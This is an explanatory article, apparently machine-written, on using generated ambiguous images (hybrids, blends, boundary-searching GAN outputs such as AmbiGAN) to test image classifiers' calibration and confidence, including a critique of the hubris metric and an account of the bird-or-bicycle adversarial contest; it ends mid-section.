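# Ambiguous generated images as tests of image classifiers

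## What an ambiguous image is and how generators make one

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of animal and object. An image generator is a program that produces new pictures, either at random or on request. People have mostly tested classifiers on photographs, each with one label accepted as correct. Generators allow a different kind of test, using pictures such as a creature with a duck's bill and a rabbit's ears, a digit halfway between a 3 and a 5, or a dog with its head behind a fence. Classifiers often do badly on such pictures, and the reason is not obvious. The classifier may be weak, the picture may have no single right answer, or the generator may have produced something that belongs to none of the classes.

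### Softmax scores and decision boundaries

A modern classifier is a neural network that computes one raw score for each class. The softmax function turns the raw scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for $K$ classes into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

For example, softmax turns raw scores of 2 for duck, 1 for rabbit and 0 for cat into scores of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier predicts the class with the largest softmax score, and that score is its confidence.

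A confidence of 0.67 for "duck" can safely be read as a 67% chance that the picture shows a duck only if the classifier is calibrated, which the formula does not guarantee. In a calibrated classifier, about 80% of the predictions made with confidence 0.8 are correct, and likewise at every other level. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that older networks tended to be overconfident, while newer ones such as ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT are underconfident on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. ConvNeXt was right more often than an older Vision Transformer (86.2% against 81.8%), yet its average gap between confidence and accuracy was more than twice as large (0.094 against 0.038). A confidence of 0.6 on a strange picture may therefore be due more to the classifier's underconfidence than to the picture.

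Softmax also discards the overall size of the raw scores and uses only the differences between them, so raw scores of 8 and 8 give 0.5 and 0.5, just as 0 and 0 do. A picture with strong evidence for both duck and rabbit can therefore produce the same output as a picture with no evidence for either.

A classifier's decision boundary between two classes is the set of images to which it gives equal scores for both. Retraining the classifier moves the boundary but doesn't change the images. In *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022) show that a classifier can be uncertain about images that are not ambiguous. They ran a classifier on the 10,000 test images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and took the 300 images with the most uncertain outputs. They inspected these by eye and considered only 18 even potentially ambiguous. Some of the other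 282 were not readable digits, and some were ordinary digits that the network failed to score well. They acknowledge that the selection was subjective, but with only 18 out of 300 selected, the point would hold even if a reader disagreed about many of the images.

### When more than one class is right

$P(c \mid x)$ is the probability that image $x$ belongs to class $c$. For a photograph, this has a fairly concrete meaning. If the class is "duck", it is the share of all the scenes that could have produced exactly this picture that contain a duck. A generated picture has no scene behind it, so the probability has to be based on the judgement of people who know the classes. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the probability that a randomly selected expert would give the image each label. Researchers estimate it by asking people,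 called judges, what the image shows and recording the share who choose each class. These shares are the image's response distribution.

Weiss and colleagues define true ambiguity with this quantity: an image has it when at least two classes have a probability $P(c \mid x)$ above zero, and otherwise lacks it. The definition mentions no classifier, which is its great merit. Its defect is the zero. An image that is 99% duck and 1% rabbit qualifies just as fully as one that is 50% each. Entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is, makes the difference visible:

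$$H = -\sum_c P(c \mid x)\,\log_2 P(c \mid x)$$

An image split 50/50 between two classes has an entropy of 1 bit. The entropy falls to about 0.47 bit for a 90/10 split, about 0.08 bit for a 99/1 split, and 0 when one class is certain.

Treating vote shares as $P(c \mid x)$ is also a problem in practice. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, introduced CIFAR-10H, which adds a full distribution of human labels to each of the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) reports that all the judges agreed on only 35.7% of these images. By that standard, nearly two thirds of an ordinary photographic test set would be truly ambiguous. Most of the splits are tiny, however. The average entropy of the votes is 0.075 on a scale where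 1 means an even spread over all ten classes, and *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) gives over 80% of the same images a label uncertainty score below 0.1. Some of the splits may also come from judges' mistakes rather than from the pictures. Suppose every image were perfectly clear and each of 51 judges (the number Singh and Pakrashi give per image) pressed a wrong key 1% of the time. About 40% of the images would still show a divided vote.

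In practice, an image is ambiguous if informed people would give substantial probability to more than one class, and researchers set different thresholds for "substantial". For their ambiguous test sets, Weiss and colleagues kept only images whose two label probabilities differed by at most 0.25, so the most uneven split they allow is 62.5/37.5, which has an entropy of 0.95 bits. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) count an image as a success if two target classes together receive at least 80% of judges' answers and each receives at least 10%. A 90/10 image passes that rule with less than half the entropy of a 62.5/37.5 image. A count of ambiguous images is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rule was used.

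Entropy alone cannot identify an ambiguous image either, because it ignores which classes share the probability, so one also has to look at the distribution of responses. If judges spread their answers for an unreadable smudge evenly over ten digits, its entropy is 3.3 bits. A duck-rabbit, with answers split between two classes, has at most 1 bit.

### What a good answer looks like

An ideal classifier would output $P(c \mid x)$. There is a mathematical reason to want this and not, say, full confidence in the majority class. The usual training penalty, log loss, is $-\log q$, where $q$ is the score the classifier gave to the label that turned up. Suppose that 70% of experts would label an image "cat" and 30% "dog". The expected penalty for a cat score of $q$ is

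$$-0.7\,\log_2 q - 0.3\,\log_2(1-q)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $q = 0.7$. The average penalty is then 0.88 bits, compared with 2.00 bits for a classifier that outputs 0.99 for cat. Tao and colleagues state the general result that log loss against the full distribution of labels has its unique minimum where the output equals that distribution.

This works only if the labels preserve the disagreement between annotators. Most datasets record only the majority label, so a 70/30 image enters training as 100% cat. Tao and colleagues built a toy dataset with one 70/30 cluster and applied temperature scaling, a standard method that corrects a classifier's confidence by dividing its raw scores by a constant. Calibration error fell from 3.25% to 1.11% when measured against the majority labels, but rose from 6.26% to 9.64% when measured against the true distribution, with the remaining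 error concentrated in the ambiguous cluster.

Ambiguous images are easy to confuse with other kinds of problem images. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a system that looks for cancer in ultrasound images. An image that lacks the information to decide is ambiguous, and the system should answer with a probability. An image showing an implant of a kind that was rare in training is off-distribution, meaning unlike the images the classifier trained on, although a doctor may read it easily. A picture that is not an ultrasound is invalid, and the system should refuse to answer because the picture belongs to none of the classes. A mislabelled image has the wrong recorded label, but the picture itself may be clear.

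| Kind of image | What people say | What an ideal classifier would output | What output would be a fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ambiguous | They divide between classes, or name more than one | Scores that match the division, such as 0.5 duck and 0.5 rabbit | Near-certainty in one class, or a high score for a class nobody sees |
| Invalid | "None of these", if the question allows it | A refusal or a separate "none" class; no set of scores over the listed classes is right | High confidence in any listed class |
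| Off-distribution | Often they agree at once, as on a pencil sketch of a duck | Whatever matches people's answers, here a high score for duck | A wrong class, above all a confident one |
| Mislabelled | They agree on a class other than the recorded one | A high score for the class people see, which the test will mark as an error | A high score for the recorded label, which the test will mark as correct |

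The rows overlap. A generated duck-rabbit is ambiguous to people and probably also off-distribution for a classifier trained only on photographs. It can also be unclear whether an image is mislabelled. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, had people re-label a sample of MNIST, and the majority label differed from the original for about 3% of the digits. But MNIST labels come from the writing process, so a digit that its writer meant as a 4 and everyone else reads as a 9 is arguably a badly written 4 with a correct label.

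### Uncertainty in the data and in the model

Researchers often describe these differences as aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the data. The picture does not determine a single class, so more training would not help. Epistemic uncertainty lies in the model, which has not learned enough to identify the class even though the picture determines it. On this view, the 50/50 duck-rabbit is a case of aleatoric uncertainty and the implant is a case of epistemic uncertainty. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that a classifier that knew $P(c \mid x)$ exactly would have no epistemic uncertainty about image $x$, even if several classes were still possible.

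A popular way to measure aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is to train several models and compare their outputs. The entropy of the average output is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the individual outputs is the aleatoric part, and the remainder, which grows as the models disagree, is the epistemic part. If two models both output 50% duck and 50% rabbit, the total is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If one outputs 100% duck and the other 100% rabbit, the total is still 1 bit, but all of it is epistemic.

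The separation is much less clean in real networks. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, cite experiments in which the aleatoric and epistemic estimates from a wide range of methods had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. They also show that the definitions conflict. If a learner has narrowed the possibilities to two models that make opposite predictions, its epistemic uncertainty is at a maximum when measured by the models' disagreement, but close to a minimum when measured by how many models remain possible. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) attributes such conflicts to researchers having only two terms for the several quantities they want to discuss.

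*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) also proves that some uncertainty is neither in the data nor removable by any amount of further data of the kind the model meets in use, although a single observation of another kind removes it. Whether a task counts a plastic duck as a duck may be an everyday example. More photographs of live ducks would never settle it, but one line from whoever set the task would. The two terms are still useful for asking whether more training would help with a given picture, but numbers meant to measure either one deserve more suspicion.

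### Hybrid, blended and occluded images

Generated images can be hard to classify for different reasons. A hybrid image has clear features of two classes, such as a duck's bill and a rabbit's ears. A blended image has features between those of two classes, such as a loop too open for an 8 and too closed for a 3. An occluded image hides or lacks the parts that would identify the object. Occlusion most directly fits the account of Weiss and colleagues, who trace ambiguity to missing information that even a perfect expert cannot supply.

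These names describe how a picture is built, and how people respond to it cannot be inferred from the name. Judges may all call a hybrid a duck if the ears are small enough. They may also decide that a creature with a full bill and full ears is neither a duck nor a rabbit, which makes the image invalid.

Hertzmann (2019), in *Visual Indeterminacy in GAN Art*, distinguishes bistable pictures from indeterminate ones. A bistable picture has two contradictory but internally consistent readings, as Rubin's vase can be seen as a vase or as two faces. An indeterminate picture seems at first to show a real scene, but the viewer never finds a coherent reading. He considers a merely blurry picture ambiguous but not indeterminate. By this test the duck-rabbit drawing is bistable, but Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*,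 class it as a form of indeterminate imagery, so the terms are not settled. *Toward Quantifying Ambiguities in Artistic Images* (2020) describes some pictures that confuse at first and then suddenly resolve, and others that look simple at first and grow more perplexing. A judge who sees a picture for half a second may therefore well give a different answer from one who can study it at length.

### How generators make images between classes

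An autoencoder has two networks, an encoder that compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called its latent code, and a decoder that rebuilds the image from the code. Training reduces the difference between the original and the copy. After training, the decoder alone can turn any code into a new image. Interpolation means picking a code on the line between two known ones, $z = (1-t)\,z_1 + t\,z_2$, where $t = 0.5$ gives the midpoint. The image decoded from the midpoint may not look like a mixture of the two originals. Weiss and colleagues show a latent space in which the line from 0 to 7 runs through the region of the 4s, so their generator, AmbiGuess, uses a separate autoencoder for each pair of classes. Ambiguous-MNIST, an earlier dataset, was made by decoding mixtures of two digits' codes and taking labels from an existing MNIST classifier. When Pavlovic and colleagues showed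 a sample of it to people, the majority label changed for about 33% of the images. Those images fail label preservation, the criterion that a generated image still shows the class it was meant to show.

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, also has two networks, but they compete. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, the discriminator tries to tell generated images from real ones, and each improves against the other. One can interpolate between two lists of random numbers just as between two latent codes. GANs also produce strange, unintended mixtures. Hertzmann hypothesized that they compose objects and textures continuously, without firm outlines, so that parts of one object bleed into another. He expected any powerful but imperfect generator to produce this effect, and the effect to fade as generators improved.

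Diffusion models, the family behind Stable Diffusion, start from pure noise and remove a little of it at each of many steps, using a network that has learned to estimate the noise in a noisy image. Left alone, this produces a plausible image of no particular class. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021) describes classifier guidance, which steers the process with a classifier's gradient, the direction in which small changes to the image raise the score of class $c$ fastest. Each step then follows

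$$\nabla_x \log p(x) + s\,\nabla_x \log p(c \mid x)$$

where $\nabla_x \log p(x)$ points towards more natural images, $\nabla_x \log p(c \mid x)$ points towards class $c$, and $s$ sets the strength of the steering. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, removed the need for a separate classifier. Their method makes one estimate with the class or text prompt and one without it, and exaggerates the difference by a factor that users set as the guidance scale.

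Either kind of guidance normally works against ambiguity. *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025) finds that classifier guidance essentially pushes images away from the decision boundary, which helps when the image should clearly show one thing, such as a duck. To make an ambiguous image, one has to change the target. For their duck and rabbit experiment, Hu and colleagues interpolated between the numerical codes of the texts "a duck" and "a rabbit" and used the result to guide Stable Diffusion. Wei and colleagues changed the classifier's target instead. Their "uncertainty guidance" minimises the cross-entropy $H(p, q) = -\sum_c q(c)\,\log p(c \mid x)$, where $q$ gives, for example, the digits 3 and 7 a probability of one half each. Their "controversial guidance" adds two such penalties, one pushing the first classifier's output towards 3 and the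 other pushing a second classifier's output towards 7.

Both methods aim at the boundaries of particular classifiers, and an image near such a boundary may be clear to a person or may look like nothing at all. Wei and colleagues hypothesized that networks and people have similar boundaries, and tested this on 19,943 generated digits. On average, judges' answers fell almost entirely on one or both of the intended digits for close to 80% of the images, but that figure includes images that nearly everyone read as a single digit. The data also contain only about six answers per image (116,715 in all), so one dissenting judge makes up 17% of the vote, enough to clear the 10% threshold. The question was also a forced choice with no option such as "neither", so a judge who saw no digit still had to name one.

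## The case for testing classifiers on images with no single right answer

Some researchers think classifiers should be tested on images with no single right answer, because such images will come up in use and ordinary test sets contain very few. Teixeira, Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Hubris Benchmarking with AmbiGANs*, give medical examples, such as a skin lesion or a shadow on a lung scan that could be benign or malignant. Weiss and colleagues found only 18 possibly ambiguous images among the MNIST digits they inspected.

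Suppose a scan is equally likely to show a benign or a malignant condition, and a classifier gives "benign" a score of 0.98. Either label is reasonable, but the score should be 0.5. Accuracy doesn't reveal this error, because any classifier will be right on about half of such scans, whether its scores are 0.51 or 0.98. The average log loss does, at 2.84 bits compared with 1 bit for a score of 0.5. If a hospital asks a doctor to look at every scan with a confidence below 0.9, no doctor will see this one, and about half of the patients with such scans will get the wrong answer.

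An ordinary calibration test could easily miss overconfidence on ambiguous images. Suppose 1% of the images in a test set are split 50/50 between two labels, and a classifier gives each of them a confidence of 0.98 but is perfectly calibrated on the rest. Its average confidence would exceed its accuracy by less than half a percentage point overall, but by 48 points on a test set containing only the ambiguous images. This is the main reason to generate such images in bulk, and it depends on the images really being ambiguous.

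### Searching for a classifier's boundary

The early methods looked for images near the decision boundary of one particular classifier. Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020), in *SINVAD*, wanted test images that might plausibly occur, whereas a search over raw pixels tends to end in something like television static. They therefore searched the latent codes of a variational autoencoder, a type of autoencoder trained so that randomly drawn codes also decode to plausible images. The search starts from the code of a real test image $i_0$ and adds random noise to make a population of similar codes. A genetic algorithm then repeatedly combines and alters the codes, keeping those whose decoded images $i$ have the lowest value of

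$$f(i) = \begin{cases} \infty & \text{if the classifier's prediction has not changed} \\ |E(i) - E(i_0)| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $E$ is the encoder. The first line excludes every image that the classifier still assigns to the original class. Among the others, the search prefers the one most similar to the original, so it should end just across the boundary. One of the resulting digits could be a 4 or a 9.

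To check that the images were near the boundary, Kang and colleagues switched off random neurons in the classifier and measured how much its scores changed. The sum of the scores' standard deviations over the classes was 0.75 for the generated digits and 0.14 for ordinary test digits. This is good evidence that the classifier was close to giving the generated digits a different label, but it doesn't show that a person would hesitate over them, which Kang and colleagues judged by looking at the images.

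They also showed that the search can find a real fault. They trained a series of networks, each with more of the 0 and 1 labels mixed up, then searched for images that would make each network confuse the two digits. The search's success rate rose early, while the error rate on the ordinary test set barely moved until many labels were mixed up. This is a strong result for boundary testing, but it doesn't depend on the images being ambiguous to people.

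SINVAD's basic search accepts whichever class lies nearest. Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, built a tool called Mimicry that aims at a particular pair of classes. It uses StyleGAN, a GAN whose latent code has several layers. The early layers mostly control shape, the middle ones texture and the last ones colour. Mimicry generates an image that the classifier recognises, takes the classifier's second most likely class as the target, and generates an example of that class too. It then mixes the two codes layer by layer:

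$$w' = \kappa\, w_0 + (1-\kappa)\, w_g$$

Here $w_0$ is the code of the original image, $w_g$ is the code of the target image, and $\kappa$ contains a separate weight for each layer. An optimiser adjusts the weights to make $|q_1 - q_2|/(q_1 + q_2)$ small, where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the classifier's scores for the two classes. Scores of 0.5 and 0.4 give 0.11, and equal scores give 0. A second objective favours mixtures that differ from earlier ones.

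Mimicry needs only the classifier's scores, not its internal workings, but it can take up to 15,000 predictions to make one image. Weißl and colleagues tested it on five datasets, from MNIST to ten classes of ImageNet. Its images were closer to the boundary than SINVAD's on all five, although the difference on MNIST was not statistically significant. They also strayed from the intended boundary less often. On ImageNet, the original class dropped out of the classifier's top two for 7% of Mimicry's images, compared with 59% of SINVAD's.

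### Training a generator to find the boundary

Both of those methods run a new search for every image. *GASTeN* (Cunha, Soares and colleagues, 2023) instead trained a GAN to produce images that a given classifier scores with low confidence. The method handles two classes at a time, and the classifier gives each image a score between 0 and 1, with 0.5 as the boundary. The GAN's generator, which turns random numbers into images, first goes through some ordinary GAN training. It then also receives a penalty proportional to the distance between the classifier's score and 0.5. It was hard to get images that were both realistic and close to the boundary.

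Teixeira, Gomes and colleagues (2024), in *GASTeNv2*, restored two layers of the standard GAN design that the first version had replaced, and changed the penalty. The generator now minimises

$$L_G = L_{\text{GAN}} + \alpha\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2 + \frac{(C(G(z)) - 0.5)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right]$$

The GAN loss, $L_{\text{GAN}}$, falls when the discriminator classifies generated images as real, so it pushes the images towards realism. The bracketed term comes from the formula for a normal distribution centred on 0.5 with variance $\sigma^2$, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. An image with a score of 0.9 is 0.4 from the boundary, so the squared term is $0.16/0.2 = 0.8$ when $\sigma^2 = 0.1$ and $0.16/0.02 = 8$ when $\sigma^2 = 0.01$. For a score of 0.6, the values are 0.05 and 0.5.

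The variance in the new penalty is a fixed setting, so $\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2$ is a constant and has no effect on what the generator learns. The rest of the penalty is the squared distance from 0.5 multiplied by $\alpha/2\sigma^2$, so halving $\sigma^2$ does the same as doubling $\alpha$. Together they act as one setting, which decides how much realism to give up for scores nearer 0.5. Teixeira and colleagues say the main advantage of the new penalty is that the variance adjusts how far scores may stray from 0.5, but changing $\alpha$ has the same effect. Squaring the distance does make a difference, because the old penalty pushed a score of 0.9 towards the boundary no harder than a score of 0.6, while the new one pushes it four times as hard.

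They tested the versions on MNIST 5s and 3s with three very small classifiers, and generated 10,000 images for each combination. The table gives the results for the least and most accurate classifiers. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares statistics of the generated and real images, and a lower value means the two sets are more similar.

| Version | Scores from 0.4 to 0.6, classifier with 91.9% accuracy | Scores from 0.4 to 0.6, classifier with 96.3% accuracy | FID, in the same order |
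| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original design and penalty | 2,620 | 1,579 | 5.8 and 11.8 |
| New design, original penalty | 6,756 | 4,595 | 20.5 and 24.7 |
| New design, squared penalty | 6,613 | 5,074 | 26.6 and 32.8 |

Most of the gain in boundary images came from the new design, and the images became less like real digits. In every version, the more accurate classifier gave fewer boundary images, and they were less realistic. This would be expected if some images near the weaker classifier's boundary were there because the classifier was weak, rather than because the digits were ambiguous. Three tiny networks, each trained for one pass through the data, are not enough to settle this.

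### AmbiGAN and the hubris measure

A more basic limitation of GASTeN as a test of overconfidence is that it selects images that the classifier under test scores near 0.5. If such an image is ambiguous, that score is correct and reveals no fault. Testing for overconfidence requires ambiguous images chosen independently of the classifier's output.

Teixeira and colleagues introduced AmbiGAN in 2025 to generate images with "universal ambiguity", meaning that different classifiers all have low confidence in how to label them. It keeps the GASTeNv2 loss but replaces the single classifier with an "ambiguity estimator", the average score of 50 classifiers. These differ in number of layers, size and starting weights, and each was trained on its own part of the data. The generator and discriminator train for 100 passes through the data without the estimator, then for 50 more with it, while the classifiers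 stay fixed.

The team generated three sets of 5,000 images for each of three tasks, with each set coming from a separate training run. The tasks were telling handwritten 9s from 8s, dresses from T-shirts, and chest X-rays with pneumonia from those without. They replaced the last layer of two pretrained networks, ConvNeXt and a Vision Transformer (ViT), with a single output and trained both further on the real images for each task. The accuracies in the table are for real images, and the other columns are for generated ones. "Distance" is the average distance of the classifier's score from 0.5, so a value of 0.48 means an average confidence of 0.98.

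| Task | Accuracy, ConvNeXt / ViT | Distance, ConvNeXt / ViT | Hubris, ConvNeXt / ViT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 or 8 | 99.95% / 99.07% | 0.48 / 0.39 | 0.97 / 0.89 |
| Dress or T-shirt | 98.30% / 93.97% | 0.48 / 0.33 | 0.96 / 0.80 |
| Pneumonia or normal | 95.38% / 90.63% | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.97 / 0.92 |

ConvNeXt was more accurate on every task and also more confident about the generated images. Teixeira and colleagues conclude that ViT may be the better choice where ambiguous cases matter, as in medical diagnosis. They suggest that ConvNeXt's depth may amplify its confidence, but did not test this. Hekler and colleagues, by contrast, found ConvNeXt underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The tasks and training differ between the two studies, but a network can evidently be underconfident on one kind of image and nearly certain on another.

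The last column is harder to interpret. The team define hubris as

$$1 - \exp\left(-\frac{KL(\hat{y}\,\|\,\text{Ref})}{KL(U\,\|\,\text{Ref})}\right)$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the distribution of the classifier's scores, $U$ is a uniform distribution of scores between 0 and 1, and Ref is a point mass at 0.5, meaning a distribution that always gives exactly 0.5. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $KL(P\,\|\,Q)$, measures how far distribution $P$ is from distribution $Q$. It is infinite whenever $P$ gives some probability to an outcome that $Q$ rules out. A point mass at 0.5 rules out every other score, so the denominator is infinite, and so is the numerator for any classifier that ever outputs something else. The formula as printed therefore has no value, and the paper doesn't explain how the team got finite numbers from it.

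They may have treated each score $s$ as a pair of class probabilities and averaged its divergence from an even split:

$$d(s) = s\ln\frac{s}{0.5} + (1-s)\ln\frac{1-s}{0.5}$$

$d(s)$ is 0 at a score of 0.5 and 0.693 at a score of 0 or 1, and its average over uniformly random scores is 0.193. The highest possible hubris would then be $1 - e^{-0.693/0.193}$, or about 0.97, rather than 1. All the hubris values in the table are consistent with this reading, given the distances next to them. If this reading is correct, ConvNeXt is at or very near the maximum on all three tasks.

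The exponential distorts comparisons, whichever divergence the team used. A classifier with uniformly random scores gets a hubris value of $1 - e^{-1}$, or 0.63, which seems high for random scores. On the clothing images, ConvNeXt's divergence is twice ViT's, with ratios inside the exponential of 3.2 and 1.6, but their hubris values of 0.96 and 0.80 look fairly close. The paper's summary that ConvNeXt is ten percentage points more overconfident therefore has no direct meaning. The ranking still holds, because the plain distances give the same order.

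Gomes and van Rijn, who wrote AmbiGAN with two others, use a simpler measure in *Interpretable Generative Stress Testing*, a paper with Teixeira and other colleagues. The measure is how far the classifier's scores for each image diverge from a target of 0.5 for each of two classes and 0 for the rest. If the classifier gives a dog 0.48 for golden retriever and 0.42 for labrador, the divergence is 0.11. With scores of 0.10 and 0.88, it is 0.52. The divergence is finite as long as neither of the two scores is exactly zero.

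### Are the AmbiGAN images ambiguous?

None of this shows overconfidence unless the images are ambiguous. AmbiGAN's loss doesn't ensure that they are ambiguous even to the 50 classifiers, because it uses only the average score. If 25 classifiers give an image 0.02 and the other 25 give it 0.98, the average is 0.5 and the squared penalty is zero, so the image passes as universally ambiguous even though every classifier is nearly certain. The ensemble's total uncertainty is 1 bit, of which about 0.86 is epistemic, meaning that it comes from disagreement among the classifiers.

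The missing part is easy to write down. If $s_i$ is the score from classifier $i$ and $\bar{s}$ is the average,

$$\frac{1}{50}\sum_i (s_i - 0.5)^2 = (\bar{s} - 0.5)^2 + \frac{1}{50}\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2$$

AmbiGAN penalises the first term on the right but not the second, which is the disagreement between classifiers. In the example, the second term is 0.23. With $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, including it would add a penalty of 1.15, more than the 0.8 for an image that all 50 classifiers score at 0.9. Averaging the penalties instead of the scores would include this term and fix the problem. The published check on the generator also uses the average score, which was typically 0.06 to 0.08 from the boundary, so it doesn't show how often the classifiers disagree like this.

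Other researchers treat disagreement and shared uncertainty as different things. Wei and colleagues have separate methods for the two. *Robust Ambiguity Detection (RAD) From Model- and Feature-Space Consistency* (2026), which uses data other than generated images, similarly distinguishes cases on which models disagree from cases on a boundary the models agree about. An average score of 0.5 could come from either. In a heart-failure dataset, all the ambiguous patients were on an agreed boundary, while data from a gamma-ray telescope contained both kinds of case.

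Teixeira and colleagues do not report asking human judges, who could have settled the matter. They inspected the images themselves for realism and ambiguity, and chose 9s and 8s, and dresses and T-shirts, partly because those are easy to inspect. They describe the digits and clothing as clearly realistic and ambiguous. For the X-rays, they acknowledge that human labelling could provide further validation. That understates the need, since telling an ambiguous X-ray from a malformed one presumably takes a radiologist. The evidence for SINVAD and both versions of GASTeN also comes from the researchers' own inspection. Weißl and colleagues did recruit judges for Mimicry, about 20 valid ones per dataset, and asked them to select every class they recognised or "Not applicable".

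Measures of image quality can't replace judges here. FID for the digits rose from 3.2 to 17.7 when the ambiguity estimator was added to the training. A digit halfway between an 8 and a 9 should raise FID because real digits like that are rare, but a badly drawn digit should raise it too. The AmbiGAN paper notes that its image metrics don't measure ambiguity.

The best reply is that agreement among varied classifiers is at least independent of the classifier under test. ConvNeXt and ViT did not help choose the images, so nobody can say that the generator was built to exploit their particular weaknesses. The team also measured hubris against a second estimator that was not used to train the generator, and ConvNeXt still scored higher than ViT on all three tasks. On digits from Ambiguous-MNIST, which AmbiGAN did not produce, ConvNeXt scored 0.97 and ViT scored 0.92.

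This reply is strong, but the 50 classifiers are only partly independent of the networks under test. They all learned from the same collection, so they may share its gaps. They also had much less training data. MNIST contains about 12,000 training images of 8s and 9s, so if the classifiers divided them equally, each was trained on about 240. A digit that is hard to classify for 50 networks trained on so few images may be clear to a large pretrained network that has seen many more, in which case that network's confidence is justified. Gomes and colleagues list as an open question whether images near a decision boundary are ambiguous, hard, noisy or off-distribution.

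Suppose, for illustration, that every image is either completely clear or split 50/50. An ideal classifier's score would be 0.5 from the boundary on the clear images and exactly on it for the others. ViT's confidence, measured as its average distance from the boundary, would then be justified if 66% to 82% of the images were clear, depending on the task, while ConvNeXt's would require 96% to 98%. Both can't be right about the same images, so either ConvNeXt is overconfident or ViT is underconfident. If even a tenth of the images are evenly ambiguous, ConvNeXt is overconfident on this calculation. But the calculation doesn't apply if many of the images show neither class, because a single output can't represent "neither" and a score of 0.5 would be no more correct than 0.98.

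## The case for counting only mistakes on clear images

A stricter view is that a classifier can be mistaken about an image only if the image has a right answer, and that a generated image has one only if people agree on what it shows. On this view, a classifier that gives a duck-rabbit a score of 0.98 for "duck" may be badly calibrated, but it has not made a mistake, so the image should not count against it.

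Counting only mistakes on clear images avoids the doubts about the AmbiGAN images. Asking people what those images show would help, but it takes many judges to establish a 50/50 split, and radiologists may split differently from medical students. When everyone sees a bicycle and the classifier answers "bird", there is no probability to estimate, the choice of judges makes little difference, and the answer is wrong whether or not the classifier is calibrated. Researchers who want tests on ambiguous images would also call this a mistake, so the disagreement is about whether anything else should count.

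### The bird-or-bicycle contest

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest based on this view. An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model fail. Researchers had mostly made them by slightly changing the pixels of a labelled photograph, so they could assume that the original label still applied. In this contest, attackers could submit any image. *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) mentions pictures from a generative model as one possibility. The organisers had no original label to rely on, so they needed people to decide what each image showed.

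The judges had three answers to choose from: an unambiguous bird, an unambiguous bicycle, or "ambiguous / not obvious". The third covers both ambiguous and invalid images, for which Brown and Olsson give the examples of a bird riding a bicycle and random noise, respectively. The organisers would discard both kinds. At least three judges would look at each submission, and it would count only if all of them were certain of the same class.

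Brown and colleagues define a confident mistake as giving an image one class when the judges unanimously give it the other. The classifier could abstain, using any method its designers chose, and lost nothing by abstaining on an attacker's image. But a single confident mistake would defeat it, and attackers had full access to its code and trained weights. The first classifier to go 90 days undefeated would win half of the prize money.

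A classifier that always abstained would never make a confident mistake. To rule this out, the organisers kept a private set of ordinary bird and bicycle photographs. A classifier could abstain on up to 20% of these and had to be right about the rest. A classifier that recognised only ordinary photographs and abstained on any other picture could still win in principle, and Brown and colleagues explicitly accept this. Winning would therefore show that a classifier can avoid mistakes on strange pictures of birds by abstaining, but not that it can recognise the birds.

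The main contest seems never to have opened. The organisers began with a warm-up that used 2,100 fixed attacks, all of them pixel changes, rotations or shifts applied to existing images. The scoreboard in the contest's code repository, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, gives each classifier's accuracy on the 80% of images it was most confident about. An ordinary network trained on ImageNet scored 100% on clean images but 1.6% against one of the pixel attacks. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a classifier that scored 100% against every attack. In a status note from April 2020, preserved by the software index Ecosyste.ms, the organisers said they were verifying this entry and preparing to launch the full contest. The code last changed in September 2020, according to Good First Issue's *unrestricted adversarial examples*, a listing updated in December 2025.

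The perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, because Brown and colleagues had published a trivial defence that adds random noise to each image and outputs only scores of 0 or 1. It completely stopped both pixel attacks without making the classifier any better at telling birds from bicycles. The warm-up also didn't need anyone to judge new images, so the most original part of the contest remained a proposal.

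### Clear images that are not realistic

Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, did put generated images before judges. They used BigGAN, a GAN that produces images of any requested ImageNet class. Its generator builds an image in a series of layers, each of which passes a large set of numbers, called activations, to the next. Dunn and colleagues added small changes to these activations:

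$$a_i = g_i(a_{i-1}) + p_i \odot \sigma_i$$

Here $g_i$ is the generator's $i$-th layer, $p_i$ is the change, and $\sigma_i$ is how much each activation normally varies. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies each number in $p_i$ by the matching number in $\sigma_i$, so activations that normally vary more receive larger changes. Changes in early layers affect large features such as an object's shape, while those in late layers affect edges and texture.

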